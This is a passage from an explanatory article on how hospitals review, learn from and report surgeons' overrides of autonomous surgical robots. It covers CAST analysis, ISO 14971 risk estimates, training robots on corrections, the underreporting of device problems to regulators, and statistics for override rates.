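The training gap is still there, in the fourth row. But the first three rows all show that neither the software nor the people at the table had up-to-date information about where the tumor was, which the chain of causes missed. No component broke, and CAST is best suited to events like this because it does not depend on finding a failed component.

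Wong and Pawlicki summarize a real radiotherapy case in which therapists treated a breast cancer patient using the wrong reference surface, which the positioning system had loaded by default. The therapists noticed that the patient's position was off by less than the threshold for action, and continued. Investigators using CAST traced the error to the default and to the lack of clear guidelines for troubleshooting. They also learned that other centers in the same organization had had similar incidents and that staff had not widely discussed them.

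In healthcare comparisons, CAST has identified more causal factors than root cause analysis. Identifying more factors does not necessarily reduce injuries, and healthcare staff find the control diagram hard to understand and draw. Still, hospitals can use CAST routinely. *When a checklist is not enough* describes a team that used it to analyze events, including delays and missing equipment, collected every week from 380 complex heart operations. A hospital without the expertise could keep its usual root cause analysis and add a question about what information each controller lacked.

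### Whether reviews lead to effective changes

The evidence is discouraging. Bowditch and colleagues used Department of Veterans Affairs criteria to sort the recommendations in their 300 investigations by how likely they were to work and last. Strong recommendations, such as engineering controls, depend little on people changing their behavior. Medium ones revise policies or standardize tools, and weak ones rely on training or reminders.

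Only 6% of the recommendations were strong, while 51% were medium and 43% weak. One investigation in five had at least one strong recommendation, and one in ten had no recommendations and no contributing factors. The researchers classified almost half (47%) of the contributing factors as concerning the people involved. In 32 investigations, all the contributing factors were of this kind. Yet nearly every report stated that the investigators had taken a systems approach.

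These incidents all had the highest harm rating, and investigators probably spend less time on near misses. Only 8 of the 300 mainly involved a medical device, so investigators of robot incidents might do better because they have more engineering options. But the pattern also appears outside Australia. *It's time to step it up* cites a review of 302 root cause analyses in which most solutions were training, process changes or reinforced policies.

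The ratings also measure the type of recommendation, not its results, so a hospital that wants to know the results will have to measure those separately. Bowditch and colleagues write that there is little evidence linking incident investigations in healthcare to reductions in harm. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of how hospitals arrive at their recommendations, found no consensus even on how to judge whether a recommendation had worked.

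### Where the findings go

A finding should include the class of the override, the result of the replay and its assumptions, the causes, and how sure the reviewers are. It then has to reach someone who can act on it, which for a design problem is the manufacturer.

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to keep a risk management file. For each hazard, the file describes how it could lead to harm, gives the estimated probability and severity of that harm, and lists the controls with evidence that they work. After the device goes on sale, manufacturers have to collect information from its use and check whether it reveals a new hazard or shows that they underestimated a known one. The hospital can't edit the file, but it can send the manufacturer the finding and ask which entry changed as a result.

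An annex to the standard splits the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose the tumor rolls toward the needle in 1 of every 500 cuts, that the needle would reach it 41% of the time if nobody intervened, and that supervisors miss one such event in ten:

**1/500 × 0.41 × 1/10 = 0.000082, or about 1 in 12,000 cuts**

At ten cuts per operation, that is roughly one operation in 1,200. If the manufacturer's file had assumed that the tumor stays still during a cut, its estimate for this route to harm would have been zero. One well-documented override is enough to show that the assumption was wrong, but many more are needed to estimate the 1 in 500 figure.

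ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. A safer design comes first, then protective measures in the device, and finally warnings and training. For event 0417, the options might be:

| Change | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software limit | The robot pauses if the tumor moves more than 2 mm during a cut | Needs a sensor that can track the tumor while the needle is cutting |
| Interface | The screen shows that the image is not updating | The assistant may be looking at the kidney |
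| Training | Assistants learn to keep instruments off the kidney during a cut | People forget, and new staff arrive |
| Withdrawal of the function | Surgeons cut by hand whenever the kidney needs suction | Patients lose any benefit of the autonomous cut |

Withdrawing a function is often the only change a hospital can make the same day, and the withdrawal can be narrow and temporary, as in the table. A manufacturer can disable the function everywhere with an update, and may have to consider doing so if the risk is unacceptable, further controls are impractical, and the benefits do not outweigh the risk.

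Whoever approves a change should also decide how to measure its success, who will check it and when. Counting overrides alone could mislead. Wong and Pawlicki explain that when a backup barrier prevents an accident, people rarely notice that the first barrier failed. Suppose the new limit reduces overrides from 10 to 2 per 1,000 cuts, but the robot now pauses by itself 30 times. Then the tumor is moving more often than before, perhaps because assistants have come to rely on the pause. The robot should log every automatic pause as its own event.

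### Corrections as training data

If the robot learned its behavior from examples, an override can also become a new example. Imitation learning trains a program, called a policy, to copy what people did in recorded demonstrations. These demonstrations mostly show things going well, so a small mistake takes the robot into a situation they don't cover, where it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps.

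DAgger (dataset aggregation) is a 2011 method for dealing with this. The robot runs its own policy, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action, and engineers add those labels to the data and retrain. Under favorable conditions, the robot's total error then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) points out the danger of having the expert label actions without full control of the robot. In a later version, HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the expert takes over when necessary, and the takeover supplies the labels. This is very close to a surgical override, and it also requires someone to watch the robot continuously.

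Corrections can improve a policy more than additional demonstrations do. In one comparison in *VR-DAgger* (2026), which trained robot hands on household-style tasks, a policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 89% for one trained on 50 demonstrations and 50 corrections. There was little room for improvement on easier tasks, where the original policy already did well.

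The best-known surgical example is SRT-H. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that it succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in their test, which were outside the body and not in its training data. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, SRT-H carried out the 17 steps of clipping and cutting, pausing for people to load clips and change tools.

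SRT-H has two layers. A high-level policy chooses the next step and decides whether something needs correcting. If so, it issues a plain-language instruction, such as moving the left gripper closer. A low-level policy turns the instruction into motion. According to the team's *SRT-H* (2025) web page, the people collecting training data deliberately put the robot into failures, such as a missed grasp, then demonstrated how to recover. The team labeled these recoveries separately from normal demonstrations. The web page reports about 18,000 demonstrations in total from more than 30 gallbladders, while the DeepLearning.AI summary reports about 16,000 from 34.

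These failures were staged and did not come from overrides in real operations. The closest thing to an override in SRT-H's training was "HL Dagger", a stage of online fine-tuning for the high-level policy. SRT-H is therefore good evidence that a surgical robot can learn from corrections, but only indirect evidence that it could learn from a hospital's override records.

The robot also made mistakes, correcting itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science. Its high-level policy was right about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it chose the right one of 18 correction types only 70% of the time. The robot could still succeed because a missed grasp is visible and it can try again. In a preliminary comparison, it was nearly 41% slower than a surgeon. With only eight gallbladders, a robot with a true success rate of 69% would still have about a one in twenty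 chance of succeeding on all of them.

Kilmer and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the SRT-H paper, chose a different approach for tumors. They argue that SRT-H depends on detecting and correcting errors, and that a cut into a tumor may be impossible to correct. Timing is also a problem, because SRT-H's high-level policy issues an instruction only every 3 seconds, and the supervisor of Kilmer and colleagues' robot has only 3 seconds to respond.

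Learned policies have since operated on living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a policy completed an appendectomy in three of four rabbits, controlling the cutting current itself. In the fourth, a safeguard on the arm's joint limits stopped the robot at the handover, before the policy had done anything. The researchers attribute the stop to the controller, not the policy. Training on labels that recorded only success or failure would have penalized the policy for an operation it never began.

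### When an override teaches the wrong lesson

A training program can't distinguish overrides by the surgeon's reason for taking over. Suppose a hospital collects 200 camera overrides, of which 140 were for a preferred view, 10 were mistaken and 50 were necessary or precautionary. If the manufacturer trains on all of them, three quarters of the corrections teach the robot to copy a preference or a mistake. The robot might learn to keep the camera far back because the busiest surgeon likes a wide view, and the image would then show too little detail near a vessel.

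Moments without an override can also mislead. If engineers treat them as approval, a supervisor with automation bias will appear to approve everything, and actions that should have been overridden will enter the data as good behavior.

Even a justified override contains poor examples for training. A person needs some seconds to gain effective control, as in Pagliara and colleagues' bolting trials, and the motion in those seconds is hardly worth copying. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 nonmedical robots, therefore discards the first few possible starting points in each takeover. It also trains only on stretches of motion in which a person supplied every action.

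*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a different remedy for robot hands. The operator picks a moment within the last 5 seconds, the robot returns to its position at that moment, and the correction begins there, before the error has grown. A surgeon can't do this after a cut, because the tissue would still be cut. She could do it after a camera movement, or with a plan she rejected before the robot moved.

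**Reviewed labels** are the first protection. An override should become a correction only if reviewers have classed it as necessary or precautionary and confirmed that what the surgeon did next was worth copying. *AGRO-SUVIDE* (2026) illustrates why the robot's own monitor can't replace this review. The robot in that study cuts away fragments in a task modeled on removing damaged tissue. It removed three in a row in 60% of trials, or 95% when a person could step in once. Most of the remaining failures were incomplete cuts that left a thin transparent film. The monitor missed the film and passed the cuts as complete, so a program that relied on it would have stored them as successes.

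Review takes time, and necessary overrides of a good robot are rare, so manufacturers will be short of examples. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robots, describes a method called IntervenGen that generates many corrections from a few human ones. For soft tissue, the generated corrections could repeat any mistake in the model that produced them.

**Held-out tests** use close calls that engineers have kept out of training. Before release, engineers should test the new version on the situations behind earlier necessary overrides. They should also test it on ordinary cases that the old version handled well, because retraining can unintentionally damage existing skills. All data from the patients and surgeons in the test should be kept out of training. If cuts from the same kidney are in both the training data and the test, the robot can pass by recognizing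 the kidney.

**Staged release** limits the damage from problems the tests miss. At first, the new version can compute plans during real operations while the old version controls the robot, and engineers study the cases where the two differ. A few hospitals can then use the new version, with the old one ready to restore, and the rest follow if the overrides there raise no concerns. The manufacturer may also need a regulator's permission before hospitals treat any patient with the new version.

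## How close calls are reported in operating rooms today, and how many are lost

Reviewers and engineers can only work on the close calls that reach them. Suppose a surgeon sees that a knee robot is cutting 2 mm deeper than planned, stops it and finishes by hand, and the patient recovers normally. The event has to get through four steps before a surgeon in another city can find it in a public database.

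| Step | Who has to act | How the event can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Operating room to hospital | Someone who saw the event files a report | The next patient is waiting, or everyone assumes a colleague will file |
| Hospital to manufacturer | Safety staff or an engineer contacts the company | The hospital solves the problem itself, or treats it as the surgeon's choice |
| Manufacturer to regulator | The company's complaints staff decide to report it | They find no malfunction, or the law doesn't require a report |
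| Regulator to public | The regulator publishes an entry that people can find | The entry is late, has a vague code or lumps many events together |

### Reports that nobody files

A hospital's reports don't show how many near misses went unreported, so researchers often have to ask the staff. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, surveyed operating-room nurses at a hospital with two campuses in Nanchong, China. Of the 2,200 nurses whose answers they analyzed, 1,551 had seen at least one near miss in the previous 12 months. Of those, 1,073 (69.2%) had filed no reports.

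That figure is a share of nurses, and the share of events that went unreported could be higher or lower. A nurse who saw ten near misses and reported one counts as reporting, although she left out nine. If four nurses saw the same event and only one reported it, the other three may count as not reporting, although the hospital knows about the event. The questionnaire asked for numbers in ranges such as 2 to 5, so nobody can calculate the share of unreported events from the answers.

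The most common near miss was a mismatch in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Nurses notice these mismatches because they count routinely. There is no such routine check for a camera that drifts or a cutter that goes slightly too deep, so staff may well miss more of those events.

At the Dutch hospital with the confidential reporting system, staff filed 2,563 reports over 67,360 operations in three years, about one for every 26 operations. Heideveld-Chevalking and colleagues found that nurses filed 68% of them and physicians 17%. Nurses probably outnumber physicians around a surgical patient, which would explain part of the gap. The low share from physicians is still a concern for robots, because the surgeon may be the only person who knows why she took over from the robot.

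The hospital's labels can also be misleading. The hospital classed 1,300 of the reports as adverse events and 1,263 as near misses, but its definition of an adverse event included events that could have caused harm but didn't. The patient suffered no harm in 886 of the 1,300 adverse events.

Researchers who document every operation can find problems that staff might never report. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with the Senhance robot at two hospitals. The surgical teams recorded a malfunction in 3.4% of them, a collision in 7.8% and limited robot motion in 25.4%. The Dutch hospital's voluntary system produced 3.8 reports per 100 operations for all kinds of problems around surgery combined, so voluntary reports would probably have missed most of the collisions.

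### What companies pass on, and under which code

Companies file nearly all the reports in public databases. In *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia*, Rowe and Rowe (2026) found that Australia's national database held 140 reports on robots and navigation systems for joint replacement from July 2012 to December 2025. Companies filed 137 of them, and healthcare services filed three. In the United States, manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's MAUDE database, according to RAPS.

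These shares show only who filed the reports. A company's report may well begin with a call from a hospital, but the company then decides how to describe the event, and it has an interest in that description. Australia made reporting mandatory for healthcare facilities in March 2026, which should make it easier to compare hospitals' accounts with those of companies.

The code that a company chooses can hide an event even when the description is good. Of the 46 Australian reports on the ROSA knee robot, 27 described a difference between the planned and the actual bone cut. In one, the planned cut was 9.5 mm and the surgeon measured 13 mm. These 27 reports were spread over eight codes, and the obvious code, "output problem", appeared on only nine ROSA reports.

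Reports of a fault in the NAVIO/Cori robot's software show the same problem. The software should warn the surgeon when a planned cut would notch the front of the thigh bone, because a notch can lead to a fracture later. Between January and April 2025, companies filed 11 reports that the warning had failed. Only one report described a consequence during surgery, so most were close calls at worst. The 11 reports were spread across four codes, and a search for "software/computer failure" would have found only three of them.

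Codes also do poorly at separating AI failures from other software failures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted MAUDE reports using an international list in which one top-level category covers both ordinary software and AI systems, so an engineer who wants only the AI failures has to read the descriptions.

### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

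The best-known study of these reports is by Alemzadeh and colleagues. They used language-processing software to extract every MAUDE report from 2000 to 2013 on robots for keyhole surgery, then checked the results by hand. They found 10,624. Over the same period, US surgeons performed about 1,745,000 robotic operations, most of them with the da Vinci.

| What the report describes | Reports | Share of all reports |
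|---|---|---|
| Death | 144 | 1.4% |
| Injury | 1,391 | 13.1% |
| Malfunction | 8,061 | 75.9% |
| Other, or type not given | 1,028 | 9.7% |
| Team restarted the system | 334 | 3.1% |
| Team converted to surgery without the robot | 780 | 7.3% |
| Team rescheduled the operation | 270 | 2.5% |

The last three rows overlap with the first four and with one another. Altogether, 1,104 reports (10.4%) described at least one of these kinds of interruption.

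The malfunctions are the nearest thing to close calls in this data. In 1,019 cases the team found the problem before the operation began. In 1,557 reports, burnt or broken pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and look for them. Another 1,078 reports described instruments that moved or switched on without a command, or that failed to work. These reports included 52 injuries and 2 deaths.

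One report describes a takeover after an electronic part failed during a chest operation and the robot stopped with an error that the team could not clear. The surgeon decided to work the camera by hand instead of converting to surgery without the robot. The operation became very long, the gas that held the chest open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues attribute the injury to a combination of causes, including the failed part, poor training for such errors and possibly the surgeon's decision. The code alone would have recorded the injury but not the takeover.

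### Why these figures are not rates of harm

The percentages are shares of reported events, not of operations. Teams converted in 7.3% of reported events, which amounts to 780 of 1,745,000 operations, or about 1 in 2,200.

Even that figure is probably far too low. In series published by individual hospitals, robot failures led to conversion in an average of 0.9% of operations. The hospitals also found malfunctions in an average of 3% of operations, compared with 0.46% in MAUDE. If 3% were typical nationally, there would have been about 52,000 malfunctions, and MAUDE would have received reports of fewer than one in six. However, the hospitals' figures ranged from 0.4% to 8%, and a national rate of 0.4% would mean no reports were missing. The comparison is good evidence that many malfunctions go unreported, but the range is too wide to estimate how many.

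A report also doesn't establish what caused the harm. In a manual review of 86 deaths reported up to 2012, half of the reports attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, and 31% gave no usable cause. The event type can be wrong too, since 160 reports filed as a malfunction or "other" described an injured patient.

The number of reports in a given year depends on more than what happened in surgery that year. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013. But when Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted injuries and deaths by the date of the operation, the rate had been roughly constant since 2007, so many of the 2013 reports were probably about earlier operations. Reports of all kinds reached about 1,000 per 100,000 operations in 2013, up from an average of 550 between 2004 and 2011. The manufacturer had changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the press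 had begun covering the safety of robotic surgery.

Later writers sometimes overlook these warnings. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) presents the 83.4 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations as an incidence of complications. It also converts this figure to about 8.3 per 1,000 hours at the console, but the 2.5 hours it assumes for a routine operation would give about 0.33.

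### Newer studies of surgical robots

From January 2015 to June 2025, MAUDE received 66,651 reports on da Vinci systems, which were used in an estimated 15.9 million operations over that period. That is about 420 reports per 100,000 operations, less than half the rate at the 2013 peak. The robots may have improved, but the reports alone aren't enough to tell whether the rate fell for that reason or because of changes in what the company files.

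In *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) found 521 reports between 2017 and 2021, describing 546 events. Hardware failures during surgery made up 55.7% of them. The review *Use of the VELYS Robotic‐Assisted Solution in knee arthroplasty* discusses a wider search by Zheng and colleagues, who found 839 events for all orthopedic robots on the US market. The VELYS robot was involved in 159, of which 49 were inappropriate bone cuts, a larger share than for other robots. According to the review, this comparison may be unreliable because people did not define and report events consistently.

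Studies that don't rely on MAUDE are more reassuring about serious failures. Paciotti, Fasulo and Lughezzani (2025), in *Reliability of the da Vinci robotic surgical system*, pooled the published evidence on technical failures. They describe injuries as uncommon but say that data on how often the robot malfunctions are limited. Pham (2025) reports that when Paciotti presented figures on two newer da Vinci models at a urology meeting, a moderator called the low numbers of abandoned and converted operations reassuring. Conversions are hard to overlook because the team has to change its whole way of operating, but a surgeon who stops an arm for three seconds and then carries on may leave no trace outside the robot's log.

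### Late, missing and bundled reports

Even deaths and injuries can go unreported to the regulator. In 2013, researchers at Johns Hopkins compared nearly 12 years of FDA reports on robotic surgery with news stories and court records. The FDA data contained 245 events, of which 71 were deaths and 174 were injuries. The researchers found eight complications that companies had not reported properly. The FDA had never received reports of five of them, and reports of the other three arrived an average of 20.4 months after the event, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

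The eight cases may be an undercount because this method can only find events that reached a newspaper or a court, and close calls rarely reach either. Martin Makary, one of the researchers, told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that reporting was "haphazard and inconsistent" and that the law behind it had "no teeth".

Companies still often file reports late. MedTech Dive describes a study of about 4.4 million reports on all kinds of devices from September 2019 to December 2022. Companies filed 71% within the required 30 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, which suggests that enforcement against a few companies could reduce late reporting substantially.

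A single report, even one filed on time, can also conceal hundreds of events. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) revealed that the FDA had let companies report many injuries and malfunctions to a database the public could not see. Months after the Johns Hopkins study, the agency gave the da Vinci's manufacturer a related exemption. The company sent the FDA a spreadsheet detailing about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits, some going back to 2004, but filed only one public report for all of them, so a count of public reports would have shown one injury.

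The FDA ended the hidden program in 2019 and released millions of its reports. But it kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it did not make public, as *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) explains in its account of a new study in The BMJ. In 38% of the summary reports, the device problem field contained "insufficient information". Eleven percent of the reports wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

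### Reuters' investigation of AI-equipped devices

The TruDi Navigation System is an example of how little such reports can establish about AI. It displays the position of the surgeon's instruments inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. It is not a robot, because the surgeon moves the instruments by hand. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that the software would use machine learning to identify anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon chooses.

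In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared reports from before and after AI was added to the device. The FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years the device was on the market without AI, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterward. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports, and most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where an instrument was. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two other patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

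The rise in reports doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. The reports don't give the number of operations, so heavier use could account for some of the increase. Several people may report the same event, and publicity or a lawsuit can prompt people to file reports they otherwise wouldn't have. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries, but Reuters could not verify their claims. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the device.

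Ordinary software can also show an instrument in the wrong position. The FDA's record of a TruDi recall describes a mismatch between the true and displayed positions of the curette tip in specific models used with one software version, and lists software as the cause. This confirms a fault of the kind in the injury reports, but an error in an instrument's stored shape could produce it without any machine learning. To tell whether the AI was involved, investigators would need a log of each operation showing the displayed position, the software version and whether the AI function was on.

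Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations in which an adverse event occurred, and that there was no credible evidence connecting the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra is right that a single report can't prove TruDi caused an injury, but the same gap in the evidence prevents the company from showing that the AI was harmless.

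Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Sixteen were about Medtronic heart monitors allegedly missing abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that it had reviewed all 16, that the device had missed only one abnormal event, and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the others to how data were displayed, but did not fully explain each case. According to another report, Sonio Detect, which analyzes fetal ultrasound images, mislabeled body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

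The close calls behind such injuries are harder to find. Zain Khalpey, a cardiac surgeon, describes one in *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review. A navigation screen showed a clear path through a patient's sinus, but the guide wire met resistance. He withdrew it, checked with an X-ray and found that the screen was wrong. The article doesn't name the device or give the date, so an engineer would not know which software to examine.

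### Why people don't report

Filing a report takes time and effort that staff also need for the next operation. In the Nanchong survey, nurses who rated the reporting system one standard deviation higher had about 2.2 times the odds of having filed a report, after Li and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The rating covered whether nurses knew how to report, found it easy, got feedback and believed that reporting prevents harm.

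A better form might not double a hospital's reports. Nurses who report may rate the system more highly because they have learned to use it. But the association between ratings and reporting remained when the researchers left out the question about feedback, which was most likely to reflect earlier reporting.

Nurses who felt stronger barriers to reporting, such as fear of blame or of damage to working relationships, had about a third lower odds of having reported an event. Willingness to speak up in the operating room had no independent association with reporting, but it overlapped so much with the general safety climate that the survey could not separate the two well. A nurse who would tell a surgeon to stop might plausibly still decide not to put the event in writing.

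Keenan and colleagues found 61 US malpractice cases involving robotic surgery between 2006 and 2021. Defendants won 77.8% of the cases from 2014 onward, but the average payment was about $1.25 million. One case, in which a robot's arm moved by itself and tore a patient's liver, settled for $700,000. A near miss leaves no injured patient to sue, but the fear is that a record of it could be used in a later case to prove that the hospital knew the arm could move by itself and kept using the robot.

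One barrier to reporting in the survey was the belief that nothing will change. That belief may be accurate if a hospital collects reports and never responds to the staff who filed them. At the Dutch hospital, an 11-member committee that includes surgeons' and nurses' representatives and a technician meets every week and sends newsletters and safety alerts to the staff. The study had no comparison period without the committee, so it can't show how many reports the feedback brought in.

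### Confidential reports, legal protection and automatic capture

Aviation is the usual model for close-call reporting. Pilots can report close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States and to a program called CHIRP in the United Kingdom. NASA, which runs ASRS, has no power to punish pilots and removes names before publishing reports. The US aviation regulator also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly, which gives pilots a reason to file.

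Hospitals can copy the confidentiality of aviation's reporting system more easily than its incentive to report. A surgeon has no single regulator that could waive a penalty in return for a report, and she may fear colleagues or a court more. Unlike pilots with their passengers, surgeons also don't share their patients' physical danger.

In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses the fear that safety reports will be used in court. It lets hospitals send safety analyses to listed patient safety organizations and generally keeps those analyses out of lawsuits. It does not protect original patient records or excuse anyone from making reports that the law requires. The committee's discussion of event 0417, the invented override of the kidney robot, could be protected, but the robot's log would probably remain available to a court as an original record.

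If the robot automatically sends every emergency stop and rejected plan to the hospital's system, each event is recorded even when everyone is too busy to report it. The hospital can also measure how many events staff leave unexplained. If the log contains 60 emergency stops in a year and staff explained 45, safety staff can ask for the 15 missing explanations while people still remember.

But a log can't record every close call. Khalpey was holding the wire himself, so withdrawing it would have sent no stop signal. Automatic logging may also make surgeons more afraid of blame, since they can no longer choose which overrides the hospital sees.

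### Does confidentiality hide defects?

Patients and their lawyers have good reason to distrust secrecy. KFF Health News reports that a surgical stapler locked up during an operation at which the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was assisting. He searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016, companies filed 84 public reports of stapler injuries and malfunctions, and sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the hidden database. An injured patient who can't find such reports may be unable to show that the manufacturer knew of a defect.

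Publicity may also improve devices directly. After the FDA released the hidden reports, companies' applications for new products included stronger safety features, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Medical Device Makers Reacted to Publication of a Once-Secret Database*. Other pressures may have contributed, but a fully confidential system would lose any benefit from publicity.

The FDA defended its exemptions as a way to review well-known problems more efficiently. That justified sparing reviewers repetitive reading, but not hiding the totals from surgeons. Supporters of aviation-style reporting argue more convincingly that a system can publish hazards while keeping individuals' identities confidential. The stapler database did the opposite by concealing a product's faults.

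For a robot, the public entry could list the model, software version, function, hazard, outcome and what prevented the injury. The names and the committee's discussion would stay confidential, but the patient's record and the machine's log would remain available if the case went to court. This division seems fair, although confidentiality is harder to keep when so few hospitals own the robot that a date is enough to identify the surgeon. Publishing the quarter instead of the day would help.

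### Proposals for a shared registry

After the Johns Hopkins study, Makary called for a robotic surgery registry modeled on one that collects the outcomes of chest operations, HealthLeaders reported. Such a registry includes operations that went well, so it can supply the number of procedures, which MAUDE lacks. Keenan and colleagues also call registries an urgent priority for legislators.

Khalpey proposes a mandatory, confidential registry specifically for AI. Makary's complaint about a law without effective enforcement supports making it mandatory. But nobody can enforce a duty to report a hesitation or a bad feeling about a screen. A workable version could require manufacturers to submit the stops and rejected plans that their robots log, and keep staff accounts voluntary and protected.

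Rowe and Rowe suggest linking existing reports of device problems, counts of procedures and Australia's national joint replacement registry. Researchers could then check whether an implant failed years after a report that the robot had cut 3 mm too deep. An editorial published alongside the study of late reports argues that reports should only supplement active surveillance, in which researchers look for problems in data from routine care, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). Routine data would help researchers find injuries, but a patient's chart may not mention an override that prevented one.

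A registry could also keep events out of public view. KFF Health News found that the FDA let makers of heart devices summarize deaths recorded in medical societies' registries, with as many as 347 deaths in one filing and almost no public detail. A robot registry would need a public entry for each event, a way to merge duplicate reports, and codes that classify the same fault the same way. Otherwise the 11 failures of the notch warning could end up under four headings again.

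## What counts of close calls can and cannot show

Even a complete registry of overrides would not show which robot is safer, because a robot that hospitals use more has more chances to need an override. The count has to be divided by the amount of use, and a hospital that keeps its own records has to choose how to measure that use.

Robot A, a hypothetical example, cuts tissue under supervision. Over 400 procedures, reviewers classed 12 overrides as necessary, and no patient was harmed.

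### Procedures, minutes or actions

Robot A had 3 necessary overrides per 100 procedures. Suppose a competitor, B, had 8 in 400, or 2 per 100. B's lower rate makes it look safer, but in each procedure A cuts by itself for 20 minutes, in 5 long cuts, while B cuts by itself for 4 minutes, in 20 short ones.

| Denominator | Robot A | Robot B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 12 in 400 (3 per 100) | 8 in 400 (2 per 100) | B |
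| Autonomous minutes | 12 in 8,000 (1.5 per 1,000) | 8 in 1,600 (5 per 1,000) | A |
| Autonomous actions | 12 in 2,000 (6 per 1,000) | 8 in 8,000 (1 per 1,000) | B |

The rate of close calls per procedure matters most to patients, because they undergo the whole operation. Comparing two robots by this rate is fair only if they do similar operations. Procedures in which the surgeon never switched on the autonomous function shouldn't count.

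Counting overrides per minute that the robot moves by itself can make a faster robot look less safe. If B made the same cuts at half the speed and needed the same number of overrides, its rate per minute would halve, but its patients would be no safer.

It makes sense to measure rejected plans per action, because each plan gives the supervisor one chance to reject it. The 20 rejections in Kilmer and colleagues' experiments come to 2.5 per operation, or about one plan in five, and the second figure is more useful to an engineer. But a manufacturer could halve its rate per action by splitting every cut into two actions.

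The robot's log can supply all three denominators, so a hospital can keep them all and name the one it uses. Units can also cause confusion. According to *Influence of communication determinants on safety commitment in a high-risk workplace*, some companies calculate lost-time injuries per million hours worked and others per 200,000 hours. A factory with a rate of 5 by the first convention would have a rate of 1 by the second.

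### How much 12 overrides can establish

Robot A's 3% is an estimate, and another 400 procedures with the same robot would probably produce a different number. The Poisson distribution describes how much a count varies by chance when events are independent and the underlying rate is constant. A hospital would see 12 or more necessary overrides in 400 procedures only 2.5% of the time if the robot's true average were 6.2, and 12 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 21.0. The 95% interval therefore runs from 6.2 to 21.0 overrides, or from about 1.6% to 5.2% of procedures.

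That interval is too narrow if overrides come in clusters. Eight of the 20 rejections Kilmer and colleagues reported came from one operation, and one difficult patient or cautious surgeon could similarly account for many of Robot A's overrides.

Now suppose the manufacturer updates the software, and the next 400 procedures include 22 necessary overrides, or 5.5%. If the update made no difference, each of the 34 overrides was equally likely to fall before or after it, like a coin toss, because the number of procedures was the same. In 34 coin tosses, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 12, in either direction, happens about 12% of the time (a two-sided p of 0.12). It would have taken 25 overrides after the update to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

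So the hospital has not established whether the update made the robot worse, since the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower rate to one about four times as high. Someone should read the 22 records. If nine of them describe the same new behavior, such as a cut that starts too early, that is better evidence of a fault than the test could provide.

Injuries are harder still to judge, because there were none. A robot that injured 1% of patients would get through 300 procedures without an injury about 5% of the time, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049. This is an instance of the rule of three:

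**highest plausible rate after no events in n procedures ≈ 3 ÷ n**

After 300 procedures without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. All 800 procedures together would lower that limit to about 0.4%. A manufacturer that wanted to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 would need 30,000 procedures without an injury. Self-driving cars have the same problem. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) write in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that demonstrating a difference in severe outcomes takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

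### Watching the count as it grows

A hospital should look at the data before it reaches 400 procedures. It can divide them into blocks of 50, each of which would have 1.5 necessary overrides on average at the old rate of 3%.

A control chart plots each block's count against a limit, which people commonly set at three standard deviations above the average. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the average:

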